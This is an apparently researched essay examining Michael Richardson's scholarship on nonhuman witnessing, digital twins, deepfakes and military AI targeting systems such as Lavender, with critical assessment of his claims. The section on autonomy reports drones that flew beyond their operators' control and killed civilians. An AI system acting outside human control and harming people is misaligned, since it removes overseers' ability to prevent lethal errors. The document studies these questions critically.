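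This seems a good argument for taking damage to land seriously, but it is less clear that the sand is doing the witnessing. Scarce chose glass because she knew what had happened at Maralinga, and her audience needs to know it too. Susan Schuppli, an artist and theorist whose work Richardson builds on, says matter becomes a "material witness" only when people draw out its history and present it for public debate. Richardson drops that condition and holds that witnessing happens before any court, gallery or audience is involved.

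### Witnesses and recordings

If a woman tells a court that she saw a man running from a house, a lawyer can ask her how good the light was, and she can admit that it was poor. Nobody can question a lump of glass in this way. An engineer might be able to examine Agile Condor's software, but the pod can't reconsider its account or take responsibility for a mistake. On this view, the glass and the pod only record, and a person has to turn the record into testimony.

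The philosopher Kelly Oliver, whose theory Richardson relies on, would exclude them too. She says witnessing depends on the ability to address others and respond to them, which for her requires language and gesture. In ASAP/Journal's *Review of Michael Richardson's Nonhuman Witnessing*, Delia Byrnes makes a related distinction between passive observation and witnessing, which she says demands a response. She is explaining Richardson's idea sympathetically, but a critic could use the same distinction against him.

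Richardson replies that Oliver defines address and response too narrowly. She already treats witnessing as a relation between parties, and he sees no reason why machines or environments can't take part in it. He adds, following the geographer Louise Amoore, that people can't fully explain themselves either. This is true, but the woman in court can still explain a good deal and be sorry if she gets something wrong.

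He also raises the hardest question himself, which is where "mere registering" ends and witnessing begins. He declines to give a test because a checklist would obscure the differences between a drone sensor and a contaminated landscape, for example. This leaves the concept very loose, because if neither speech nor selection is necessary, it is difficult to say what would not count as a witness.

Richardson's best defence of the term "nonhuman witnessing" is practical. In Policy Prompt he described theories as "strategic interventions" that should help people make a better world, not as permanent descriptions of it. He stretched the word "witnessing" instead of inventing another word for machines because witnesses have so much authority in law, science and politics. He wants people to treat what happens to land or inside a targeting system with some of the same seriousness. Changing court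 procedure isn't his main aim, according to UNSW's *To navigate the modern world, we need to redefine what it means to witness*, and he doesn't think people have to rank human and nonhuman witnesses.

By this practical standard, the word "witness" works better for Agile Condor than for the glass. Calling the pod a witness prompts people to ask who set its threshold and what it left out, which they could easily miss if they think of it as a neutral sensor. Calling the glass a witness adds less to calling it evidence. But a commander might find it convenient to blame a pod that supposedly bears witness for itself. Until 1846, English law could similarly hold a moving object to account for killing someone, though in practice the owner paid. Richardson does say that he wants to keep human responsibility in view.

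The writer Madiha Tahir objects to this way of thinking on moral grounds. She complains that everything now seems to testify about drone war "except the people whose family members and neighbors have been blown to bits". Richardson quotes her and agrees that hearing those people is vital, but he also worries that human rights testimony has to fit the expectations of courts and tribunals, which struggle with violence spread across a network. His chapter gives survivors much space, and their accounts of listening for drones and searching for relatives' remains make the violence clearer than the sensors do.

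## Research on automation and arguments against military AI

Richardson's more recent research is about systems much closer to everyday life than a Reaper drone. Like Agile Condor, they turn places into data that a computer can act on, in this case suburbs, crowds and docks. He leads a project on these systems at ADM+S called "Automation and Public Space", though the centre also describes him as its co-leader.

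### Automation and Public Space

The project began in 2022 and was planned to run for three years. According to ADM+S's *Automation and Public Space*, the researchers wanted to know what different kinds of automation have in common and how places change in response to them. For example, a delivery drone needs a detailed model of the streets below it, and a council might later alter the streets to suit the drones. The researchers also asked who would organise and regulate drone traffic, and how far government policy, industry and defence priorities influence the technology. Defence priorities are relevant because Australian developers often design and test these tools close to the defence industry.

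The team includes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, the law scholar Jake Goldenfein, Thao Phan of the Australian National University, and Zoe Horn, a doctoral student at Western Sydney. Another member, Andrew Brooks of UNSW, wrote a 2021 article with Richardson about witnessing a riot. The project's partner is the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator.

Campbell (2024) reports early findings in *New ADM+S Project Film*: participants in the research saw drone delivery as a convenient answer to congestion, unsafe roads and poor public transport. The researchers asked what the companies are really investing in if their success relies on bad local infrastructure. A parent who can't safely push a pram to the shops may welcome a drone that brings milk, and may also stop complaining to the council about the missing footpath. That is plausible, but customers'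 reasons for liking a service can't show what its owners want, and the researchers leave the question open.

On crowd control, the team found that people often present predictive policing tools as neutral, although a model trained on police records may learn the prejudices in those records. The team has published the most on the project's third subject, digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a real place or process, updated with sensor data and used to predict or steer the original. Richardson published three papers on them in 2025, all with Horn and one also with Andrejevic.

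In *Digital twins and the logistical mode of prediction*, Horn and Richardson argue that digital twins predict the future in order to organise it. A digital twin simulates possible futures so that people or software can act on them. In the process, they argue, human labour, decision-making and government become subordinate to the computer system. They extend the argument to digital twins that don't work as advertised.

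In their other joint paper, *Digital twins and logistical labour*, Horn and Richardson (2025) examine an attempt by the British Columbia Maritime Employers Association to use prediction in sending dockworkers to jobs. Suppose the model predicts a light Thursday, so the association calls in forty people instead of sixty. If the ship turns out to be full, forty people have to unload it, and twenty others have already lost a day's pay. The forecast has therefore helped to shape the working day it was meant to predict. The phrase "the inversion of the 'real'" in the paper's subtitle seems to refer to this effect, in which the docks have to fit the model.

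Horn and Richardson trace digital twins back to industrial planning and say that the technology intensifies an older form of management. Employers did draw up rosters from forecasts long before they had sensors. How much the technology intensifies this management must vary from case to case. "Subordinate" is a fair word where workers can neither see nor challenge the model, but a union that could see the forecasts might use them to bargain.

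### Deepfakes and trust in real recordings

Richardson also co-leads a project on how people decide whether media is genuine, with Jean Burgess, Christopher Leckie and Anthony McCosker. ADM+S's *Generative Authenticity* lists the ABC and Germany's Hans Bredow Institute as partners and the human rights group WITNESS as a collaborator. The researchers are mapping the business of selling verification, which they call "Authenticity-as-a-Service", and plan to test competing methods in realistic scenarios. They also want to know how a system should explain its verdict to the people it affects.

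Richardson described his own worry in an interview with Policy Prompt, probably from the second half of 2024, since a host mentions that July's Jasper wildfire as recent. He thinks people can dismiss true videos once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, and he considers this a more fundamental danger than the obvious one of fake videos showing massacres that never happened. An army that has burned a village can claim that the footage was computer-generated, and whoever filmed it then has to prove otherwise. Richardson fears a "fundamental epistemic collapse", in which no recording is secure enough to settle anything.

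The American law scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already called this "the liar's dividend", and the evidence for it is mixed. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could win back support by calling a written report of a scandal false, but the tactic did little against video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before AI could generate convincing video. People may be readier to doubt a video now, but "collapse" is a much stronger claim than these results support.

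One technical answer is to attach a signed record to each file showing where it came from and how it was edited. Richardson is unenthusiastic, and told Policy Prompt that the industry's solution is often "use this Adobe product". A newspaper with new cameras can easily keep such records, but a human rights defender documenting violence in South Sudan, one of Richardson's examples, might have an old phone and good reasons to hide their location. If viewers come to expect the record, that person's genuine video could look suspicious without one.

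Some propaganda doesn't need to pass as real. In April 2026 Richardson was the guest on an Australian radio segment about the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. ABC News' *AI Propaganda Surges During War in Iran* (2026), which introduces him as a professor, describes AI-generated videos from a pro-Iran group that mocked American leaders, often as Lego-style cartoons set to rap. The White House had mixed real military footage with video games. Verification is no defence against the Lego-style cartoons because nobody would mistake them for recordings.

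### The talk on military AI

Richardson (2024) made his most direct public argument in *Military AI is Even Worse Than You Think*, a fifteen-minute talk for the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in Sydney. The recording came out on 13 November 2024. He asked the audience to picture something more like a laptop than a robot soldier. Its software collects phone locations, family relationships and search histories, estimates who will become a threat, and recommends targets. A person, the "human in the loop", then decides whether to strike.

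Richardson began by claiming that such systems are already in use, with Gaza as his main example. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine. In November 2023 Abraham reported on Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets. In April 2024, citing six anonymous intelligence officers, he reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* describes a third system, "Where's Daddy?", which alerted military units when a marked person entered the family home, so the strikes also killed others there.

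Abraham's sources said they often spent about twenty seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was male. They also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. This reply doesn't really answer the officers' account of what they did, because it mostly describes what the rules require. But the officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the software.

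These figures support Richardson's answer to people who expect AI to make war more precise. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. A slower team of analysts could be wrong twice as often and still endanger far fewer people if it produced only a few hundred names. Richardson goes too far when he says that soldiers follow the recommendations "without any scrutiny". His phrase in the Policy Prompt interview, "fairly uncritically", is closer to what the officers described.

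He also says that AI is "expanding the genocide" in Gaza. Israel denies committing genocide, while a UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that it had. The argument about targeting doesn't depend on whether the war is a genocide, because more targets with less checking would endanger civilians in any war.

### Whether people defer to the machine

Richardson then said these systems exploit people's tendency to trust technology, believe statistics and, especially in war, prefer action to inaction. He cited as evidence COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He compared Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had taken a child's scooter, with Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted and had already served five years for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden the higher risk, but Prater was the one who committed another crime.

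The two cases come from a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS had wrongly rated as higher risk 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23 per cent of white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses if the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. Whether COMPAS was biased therefore depends on which of these two reasonable definitions of fairness is used. Richardson's claim that the tool wasn't accurate is better supported. A 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found it right about 65 per cent of the time, no better than untrained people who read a short description of the defendant.

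His claim that judges "overwhelmingly follow" the software is much weaker. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so his best-known example isn't really about sentencing. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a different tool in Virginia and found that its risk scores influenced sentences, but that judges often departed from them, partly to be lenient to young defendants.

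An officer in Gaza who spends twenty seconds on a name may also be deferring to Lavender simply because he has been ordered to, whatever he thinks of statistics. Abraham's sources said that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample, and that commanders pressed for more targets. Richardson had heard a version of this objection in May 2024, when he hosted the panel *Dark Technologies* at the Sydney Writers' Festival with the journalist Antony Loewenstein and the AI researcher Toby Walsh. When Walsh said that targeting systems would make mistakes, Loewenstein interrupted to say that the destruction was wilful.

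Richardson has a reply, because he also says that AI "provides an excuse for action" and moves responsibility away from the people who should exercise judgement. This is the better argument because it works even if nobody trusts the machine. A commander who wants to bomb more houses still benefits from a list that looks scientific.

### Data and black boxes

Richardson then discussed the data used to train these systems. Police have always watched some communities more closely than others, so their records show more crime there. When police follow predictions from a model trained on those records, they return to the same communities and find more crime, which seems to confirm the predictions. He thinks a targeting system can go wrong in the same way if the people who build it regard many Palestinians as potential terrorists.

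Militaries also have the opposite problem of too little data. Attacks on a base are rare, and a clever enemy tries not to repeat them. Richardson says that to train its systems, the American military has therefore used video game software to invent threats and automated tools to create images and even smartphone metadata. He gave Policy Prompt the extreme example of a war between the United States and China, for which no historical data exist because two superpowers have never fought with modern autonomous weapons.

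Richardson's objection to synthetic data is strongest when the data simulates a war that hasn't happened, and much weaker for routine recognition tasks. An engineer can use invented pictures to train a system to recognise a truck in fog, then test it on real trucks in real fog. Nobody can run a comparable test for a future war, and the system may learn only the attacks that its designers thought of.

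He also said that neural networks work inside a "black box" that even their makers can't explain in detail. He told Policy Prompt, more strongly, that it was "impossible to know" why a model produced a particular result. He compared AI with binoculars, which narrow the view but which a person can take off.

That is no longer quite right, because specialists with full access to a model can now explain some of its answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's language models. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. They said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it doesn't give an officer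 with twenty seconds a reason he can check.

Secrecy is often a bigger obstacle to understanding an algorithm than the difficulty of interpreting it. Outsiders couldn't examine COMPAS properly because its formula belonged to a company, and better interpretability research wouldn't have given them access. Dressel and Farid matched its accuracy using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Richardson also mentions military secrecy, but he tends to conflate the two problems.

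His view of transparency is more complicated than the talk suggests. He told Policy Prompt that demands for it can flatten ways of knowing that don't fit an official framework, such as Indigenous knowledge or art, and that people should sometimes accept not knowing. He wondered whether AI systems should have a right to stay opaque too, and said he didn't have a good answer. The answer seems easier for targeting systems than he suggested, because a family whose house has been bombed has a strong claim to know why.

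### Autonomy and intelligence

Richardson agreed with a Policy Prompt host's suggestion that a machine's autonomy might matter more than its intelligence. Intelligence is how well a system can handle a difficult task, and autonomy is how much it does without a person. He thinks the media and many academics pay too much attention to intelligence. He also sees autonomy as a matter of degree, so a system that only makes recommendations has considerable autonomy if people nearly always accept them. Richardson, who calls himself "pretty anti-war", said that military strategists are often the people most worried about lethal autonomous weapons, and that many have thought carefully about the risks.

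A Russian attack in 2026 shows why the distinction is useful. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a group of drones that flew at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, beyond their operators' control. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, a task that takes little intelligence. One drone miscalculated its path near a petrol station and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. The attack also makes Richardson's advice to worry less about killer robots look dated, though in 2024 he had said only that military systems "almost always" kept a human in the loop.

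In *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, the moderator noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had confirmed using AI but said that humans make the final decisions to strike. Steven Feldstein, a panellist, thought the new feature of the war was scale, particularly in targeting with Palantir's Maven Smart System. By Richardson's argument, Cooper's assurance means little unless we know how long each person has to decide and how often they say no.

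### Resistance and the limits of "ethics"

Richardson ended the talk by calling for "collective resistance" at the ballot box and in people's own communities. He blames technology companies as much as armies. He says militaries used to drive inventions such as the internet, but Silicon Valley now pushes experimental products into the field and worries about the effects later. Witzenberger and Richardson (2025) made a related complaint about consumer products in *Microsoft cuts data centre plans and hikes prices*. Microsoft had added its AI assistant to every 365 subscription and raised prices by up to 45 per cent, and they argued that running more AI on people's own devices would shift further costs to users.

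Maven is a discouraging precedent for resistance. As Walsh recalled on the festival panel, Google employees protested against the company's work on an earlier stage of the project, and some resigned. The protest led Google to withdraw, but Palantir took over, and the American military was using Maven in Iran in 2026.

Richardson said on the panel that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because a country can hardly build a nuclear bomb in secret, given the rare materials and huge resources it needs, while an army can adapt the techniques behind ChatGPT. Walsh answered that chemical weapons are also easy to make, yet public disgust has kept them rare and stopped arms companies from selling them openly. But people can see what gas does to a body, and Walsh conceded that an autonomous drone is easier to regulate than a system like Lavender, whose victims die from ordinary bombs.

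In the talk, Richardson asked people to reject military AI. UNSW's summary says instead that he called for an ethical standard in technology, but he had been wary of "ethics" for some time. In 2022 he published the chapter "Military Virtues and the Limits of 'Ethics' in AI Research" in a collection that Phan and Goldenfein edited with two colleagues. He also pointed out in the talk that universities short of money, including his own, do research that helps military AI. A promise to do such work ethically can make it easier to accept without settling whether anyone should do it.

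Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes a binding international framework as unlikely in the short term, but argues that militaries have their own reasons to write rules against relying too heavily on AI targeting, since errors kill civilians. Such rules could still save lives in a war that public resistance had failed to prevent.

However, they would have to be specific. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, supports the policy but says the military is still reviewing how to turn it into a working standard for targeting. The article gives the hypothetical example of a commander who has to invent a checking procedure on the spot and happens to get it right, and warns that the next commander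 might not.
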